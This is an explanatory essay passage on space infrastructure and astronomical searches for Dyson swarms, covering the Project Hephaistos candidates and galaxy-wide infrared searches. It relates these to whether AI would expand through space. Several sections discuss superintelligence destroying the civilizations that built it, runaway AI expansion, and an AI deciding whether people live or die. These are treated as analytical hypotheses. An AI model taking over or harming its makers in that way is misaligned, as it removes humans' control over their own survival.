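If data centers pay for thousands of Starship flights, settlers would get a cheaper and better-tested rocket. SpaceX designed Starship to carry crews to Mars, and NASA wants it to land astronauts on the Moon as soon as 2028 and help build a base there, according to Associated Press' *SpaceX’s Starship rockets are grounded pending investigation after test flight* (2026). At $100 per kilogram, launching the 1,400 tons of shielding for a cabin 10 meters across would cost $140 million instead of about $2 billion.

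Data centers in low orbit would not fund everything a settlement needs. A Starship bound for the Moon or Mars has to refuel in orbit, which SpaceX had not yet demonstrated by November, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026). Satellites also need no air, food or gravity, so building a million of them would not teach anyone how to keep a farm alive in a sealed habitat. Settlers might also have to compete with data center operators for rockets, since replacing a fifth of the Starmind satellites every year would take 5,300 flights, or more than 14 a day.

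Lunar factories would be useful for both AI satellites and human settlements. Machines that made solar panels and metal frames from Moon rock for satellites could also make them for a town, and smelting the metal would produce oxygen as a by-product. A mass driver could throw soil into orbit to shield a habitat, though a short one could not launch people. But the owner would decide what the factories made, and if satellites earned money and homes did not, the Moon could have a large industry and very few people.

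## Observation of the sky: searches for Dyson spheres and what they say about AI

If anyone near another star has gone much further than Starmind, telescopes may be able to detect the result. Astronomers have looked for Dyson spheres since the 1980s and have not confirmed one.

### How a swarm would look

A swarm that covers a fraction γ of a star makes the star look 1 − γ times as bright and gives off the blocked energy as infrared. Astronomers therefore look for stars that seem normal in visible light but are too bright in the infrared.

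The wavelength of the infrared depends on the swarm's size. For a star of radius R* and surface temperature T*, Wright gives the temperature of a computing swarm of radius R as

T = T* (R*/R)^(1/2).

Take a red dwarf, a small and cool kind of star, at 3,300 K and with a quarter of the Sun's radius. A swarm at 0.4 times Earth's distance from the Sun would be at

3,300 × (1.74 × 10⁸ / 6.0 × 10¹⁰)^(1/2) ≈ 178 K,

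and would shine most strongly near 16 micrometers. A swarm four times as wide would be half as hot, and its glow would peak near 33 micrometers. That is well beyond 22 micrometers, the longest wavelength that NASA's WISE satellite used when it mapped the whole sky in 2010.

Dust can produce a similar glow. Newborn stars have a lot of it around them, and colliding planets or asteroids can make more around older stars. A detailed spectrum might distinguish dust from a Dyson swarm. Dust often contains silicates, which leave marks at particular wavelengths, while *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) predicts a smooth spectrum for a swarm. Large panels passing in front of the star would also make it flicker in a complicated pattern, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026).

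A distant galaxy full of warm dust can cause the same confusion if it lies behind the star. WISE blurs together everything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometers and about 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometers (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The swarm in the example would be only 0.004 arcseconds across at 700 light-years. WISE would therefore show the star, the swarm and any galaxy almost directly behind them as a single point.

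### Seven candidates and what became of them

A group at Uppsala University in Sweden looks for swarms in existing star catalogs. In 2022 it analyzed more than 100 million stars and concluded that at most about 1 in 100,000 could have the most conspicuous kind of swarm. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched for individual candidates.

"Project Hephaistos – II" started with about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years and kept the 320,000 that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometers. It compared each one with 220,745 models of stars with Dyson swarms, in which the swarms had temperatures from 100 to 700 K and covered roughly a tenth of the star or more. About 11,000 stars fitted one of the models well. A neural network then removed stars inside glowing dust clouds, and further tests removed stars that looked young, had weak signals or had visible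 neighbors. Seven stars remained, all red dwarfs.

Radio observations first hinted at another explanation. Red dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves that we can detect, but galaxies with a black hole pulling in gas often do. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the seven candidates, A, B and G. Sharper radio images in 2025 showed that the source near G was the core of such a galaxy, more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

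In a later part of *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) studied the seven stars and three similar ones, H, I and J. All ten looked like ordinary adult red dwarfs. Young stars that are still pulling in gas emit strongly at a particular red wavelength of hydrogen. The group took spectra of five of the stars. Four showed no such emission, and the fifth showed only the weak emission of an active star. This made dust left over from a star's birth an unlikely source of the infrared light, which remained unexplained.

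Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked whether the infrared light came from the stars by comparing its center in WISE's images with each star's precise position. For candidates B and C, the infrared came from a point about 3 arcseconds from the star. For C, a faint object cataloged as a probable galaxy lies 0.4 arcseconds from that point.

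The James Webb Space Telescope settled the question for D and E, which it observed in July and September 2025. The images, analyzed in the next part of *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026), show a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star. At 15 micrometers, the star supplies only about 2 percent of the light at D and 10 percent at E. Light from the galaxy behind D has traveled for more than 7 billion years, and light from the one behind E for more than 4 billion. Wherever the telescope could measure the stars separately from the galaxies, they had no significant infrared excess.

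| Candidate | Temperature of best-fitting swarm | Share of starlight covered | Evidence for a background galaxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 138 K | 8% | suggestive: a radio source almost in line with the star |
| B | 275 K | 7% | strong: radio and infrared both come from beside the star |
| C | 187 K | 14% | strong: a probable galaxy where the infrared comes from |
| D | 178 K | 16% | settled by the Webb telescope |
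| E | 180 K | 8% | settled by the Webb telescope |
| F | 176 K | 17% | ambiguous |
| G | 100 K | 13% | settled by radio images |
| H | 130 K | 10% | ambiguous |
| I | 99 K | 15% | weak |
| J | 114 K | 6% | ambiguous |

The remaining candidates may also have background galaxies. Before the Webb results, Ren and colleagues had listed D and I as the two stars with the least sign of a background galaxy, but D turned out to have one. The lack of radio detections from the remaining candidates is only weak evidence against background galaxies, because Ren and colleagues found radio detections for only 12 of 144 known galaxies of the dusty type they suspected.

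In 2024, Suazo and colleagues thought that background galaxies could explain only a minor fraction of their candidates. They calculated that about 1 star in 80,000 would have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds, and applied this rate only to stars that WISE had detected at both long wavelengths. But WISE had detected some of those stars only because a galaxy behind them made them appear bright enough. Applying the rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 such alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues think that figure is also unrealistic, because many of those galaxies would have been visible at other wavelengths and failed other tests.

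Galaxies may well explain every candidate, but nobody has yet counted enough faint ones to be sure. Explaining the original seven this way would require at least one very red, dusty galaxy for every two square degrees of sky. That is about 16 times the density found in a survey of brighter galaxies of this type, but fainter ones should be much more common.

### Searches of whole galaxies

An AI that spread from star to star could shift much of its galaxy's light into the infrared. The 2015 part of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* used the WISE space telescope to examine about 100,000 galaxies. None was turning more than 85 percent of its starlight into infrared light at the wavelengths expected from waste heat. This implies, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 such galaxies do. Fifty galaxies were bright enough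 in the infrared that they could be converting more than half of their starlight, but dust can produce the same infrared light naturally. One of the fifty is Arp 220, a well-known galaxy that is forming stars very fast.

Chen and Garrett (2021), in *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources*, tried to use radio waves to distinguish waste heat from dust. Star formation usually makes a galaxy brighter in both infrared and radio, whereas waste heat would add only infrared. Of 16,367 sources, 21 had far too much infrared for their radio brightness. Four of these were also very red, and two of the four had been studied so little that Chen and Garrett kept them as possible hosts of a civilization.

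Colder structures would glow in microwaves instead. In *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, Lacki (2016) searched a catalog covering about 3 million galaxies for galaxies hidden behind an opaque screen and found none. Radio transmitters with the power of a whole galaxy also seem very rare. At most one in a million moderately large galaxies has one, according to *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025).

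Lacki concluded that civilizations using whole galaxies are so rare that essentially none exist in the observable universe. The evidence against civilizations that take nearly all of a galaxy's starlight is good, but it is much weaker for those that take only part. *Sunscreen* (2018) notes that the Ĝ search set weaker limits on partial use, and a civilization that used 1 percent of a dusty galaxy's light would be very hard to notice.

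### Swarms built for computing

Wright's designs for computing swarms show what astronomers might expect an AI to build. A larger, colder swarm can compute more with the same starlight, but doubling the computing would take a swarm four times as wide, with 16 times the area and probably 16 times the mass. Wright therefore expects swarms to be fairly small and hot.

Some writers have imagined a "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested shells that each compute with the waste heat of the one inside. Wright found that if the computers use the theoretical minimum of energy, an inner shell adds no computation, and it reduces the total if the engines that power them are less efficient than the theoretical maximum. Nested shells could still make sense for computers that use far more energy than the minimum, as today's do. The output of such computers depends on how much power they get rather than on how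 cold they are, so each shell could reuse the same energy.

Builders without enough material for a complete swarm should place their collectors as close to the star as the collectors can survive, because the benefit of stronger light outweighs the drawback of a hotter radiator. Collectors that could work at 1,500 K would glow most strongly at about 2 micrometers. The 2024 search only covered temperatures up to 700 K, so it could have missed an AI's half-built swarm. It would also have missed a civilization that had put out its star to save the fuel until the universe is colder.

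A swarm also has to be steered to remain visible. In his 2025 study of collisions, Lacki gives the typical time before an unguided collector on a random orbit hits another as about

t = P / 2πγ,

where P is the time a collector takes to orbit the star. If candidate D had been a real swarm, P would have been about six and a half months, and with 16 percent of the star covered, t would have been about six months. A complete swarm around a smaller red dwarf, at the distance where it received as much light as Earth does, would be much more fragile. Each collector would typically collide within 18 hours, and the fragments could destroy the whole swarm in about ten minutes.

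Choosing orbits that don't cross would only delay the collisions. *Dust to Dust* considers a very sparse swarm of planet-sized panels as a way to leave a lasting sign, but even that swarm would survive for only about a million years at Earth's distance from a star like the Sun. Stars live for billions of years, so astronomers are unlikely to find the swarm of a dead civilization. If they do find a dense swarm, somebody or something is probably still steering it.

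### Whether AI ends civilizations

Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer who worked on several of these searches, proposed in 2024 that AI might explain why they find nothing. He suggested that civilizations tend to build superintelligence before they can live securely on more than one planet, and that the superintelligence destroys them. A technical civilization would then typically last less than 200 years. If one arose in our galaxy every century and lasted 200 years, only about two would exist at any time, and radio searches could easily miss both.

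But an AI that destroyed its makers might outlast them. If it lasted a billion years, it would exist as long as 5 million of those short-lived civilizations combined. If one civilization arose per century, our galaxy would have produced 50 million in the past 5 billion years. If only one in a million had left behind an AI that kept expanding, there would have been 50 such AIs. A single one could cross the galaxy in about a million years at a tenth of the speed of light.

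Garrett's proposal therefore works only if the AI is nearly always destroyed as well, or stays small. A war might destroy it by wrecking the factories and power stations it depended on before it had self-replicating machines to replace them. This could happen often, but it would have to happen almost every time. The silence also does not point to AI in particular, because nuclear war or engineered diseases could end civilizations just as early, with less risk of leaving a successor.

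By contrast, the physicist S. Jay Olson argued that an AI disaster could be one of the largest observable phenomena in the universe, because a carelessly built AI with an open-ended goal could cause a high-speed expansion that alters galaxies. In 2016 he calculated how large the region altered by an expanding civilization would appear in the sky. In each of 27 scenarios, the nearest such region typically covered between 0.1 and 10 percent of the sky. One percent is about 2,000 times the area of the full Moon.

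The galaxy surveys do not exclude this, because Olson's regions would typically be about a billion light-years away and the Ĝ search covered mostly nearer galaxies. A fast expansion would also give little warning. If it starts at a distance D and moves toward us at speed v, its first light reaches us after a time D/c and its probes after D/v. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, we could therefore see it for only a fraction 1 − v/c of the time between its start and its arrival. That fraction is 20 percent at 80 percent of the speed of light, and 1 percent at 99 percent.

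### Other readings of an empty sky

Armstrong and Sandberg made the absence of visitors more puzzling by including other galaxies. If the probes they describe are possible, probes from millions of galaxies could have reached us by now. At the density of galaxies they use, a probe traveling at 99 percent of the speed of light could have come from any of roughly a million galaxies if it left a billion years ago, or roughly 10 million if it left two billion years ago. If none of those 10 million sent anything, it seems that fewer than about 3 in 10 million galaxies produced an expanding civilization early enough to reach us.

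However, we could not have observed the opposite result. If probes had arrived a billion years ago and taken the Sun's energy, humans would never have evolved. Anyone who searches the sky for other civilizations must live somewhere that nobody has taken over yet, even if most of the universe is already occupied.

The economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues built this selection effect into their 2021 model of "grabby aliens", civilizations that expand, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent new civilizations from arising there. They assume that life must pass through several very unlikely steps before it produces a civilization. The chance of completing n such steps by time t grows as tⁿ, so with six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Since small stars shine for trillions of years, most civilizations should appear far in the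 future, and humanity seems strangely early.

Hanson's explanation is that grabby civilizations will eventually fill the universe, so any civilization that arises independently has to do so before they arrive. He and his colleagues estimate that such civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. They must be expanding very fast, because we would probably see slower ones.

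If the model is right, an empty sky is compatible with AIs that expand as fast as they can. But the model depends on planets around small stars being able to support complex life for trillions of years. If they cannot, humanity is not especially early, and no deadline is needed to explain its timing. The model also uses the empty sky as an input, so it cannot be credited with predicting it.

A simpler explanation is that life or intelligence is extremely rare. Average estimates can misleadingly suggest a crowded galaxy when the uncertainty is very large, so people often find this hard to believe. Suppose the chance that a suitable planet produces a civilization is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 10³⁰, and that our galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets. The average estimate is 5,000 civilizations, yet there is a 50 percent chance that we are alone. Biologists do not know how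 likely the origin of life was, so uncertainty this wide is not unreasonable.

The remaining possibility is that civilizations exist but seldom expand. In Ivliev's version, quiet AIs send out a few light probes as insurance. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes "mundanity", the idea that other civilizations may never reach the extreme levels of technology people usually imagine. It points out that using a whole galaxy's energy would probably take Dyson spheres around most of its stars, and that it is unclear how any civilization could build them.

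This explanation would be reassuring if it were true of AIs as well as their makers. But it has to hold for nearly every civilization and every faction within each one, because a single expansionist AI could spread across a galaxy even if a million others stayed where they were. A physical limit would be a better explanation than a shared preference, since it would constrain everyone. The problems that make Marinko doubt self-replicating machines could be such a limit, if even a superintelligence couldn't solve them.

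### What a discovery would and would not show

A confirmed Dyson sphere would prove that the engineering is possible and that at least one builder wanted that much energy. Its temperature would give a rough idea of its size, and Lacki's work suggests that it would be under active control. A lone sphere among untouched stars might mean that its builders had stopped at one star or had only just begun. A group of spheres with a clear edge would suggest an expansion in progress.

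None of this would show whether the builders were machines, or what had happened to the species that made them. Even if an AI had let starlight keep reaching its makers' planet, that planet's share of the light would be far too small to notice in a measurement of the whole star. Astronomers might learn more from radio signals or from the probes.

A search that finds no Dyson spheres is very weak evidence about what an AI made on Earth would do. Let N be the number of stars in a search, f the fraction of those stars where anyone has built a superintelligence, and q the chance that a superintelligence builds a Dyson sphere the search would detect. The expected number of discoveries is N × f × q, so an empty search limits only the product of f and q.

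Suppose Project Hephaistos would have detected every suitable swarm among its 5 million stars, and that all its candidates are false positives. If one star in a million had produced a superintelligence and every superintelligence built a swarm, astronomers should have found about five, and the chance of finding none would be 0.7 percent. The search would then be strong evidence against the idea that such AIs always build swarms. But if only one star in a billion had produced a superintelligence, the chance of finding none would be 99.5 percent even if every one of them built a swarm. Nobody knows the fraction of stars that have produced a superintelligence to within a factor of a billion, so we can learn almost nothing from the search about how likely a superintelligence is to build a swarm.

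The searches also look for very large structures. An AI that had captured only a thousandth of the Sun's output could long since have decided whether people lived or died. A swarm that captured the same share of another star's output would cover about a hundredth as much of the star as the swarms Project Hephaistos was designed to find.
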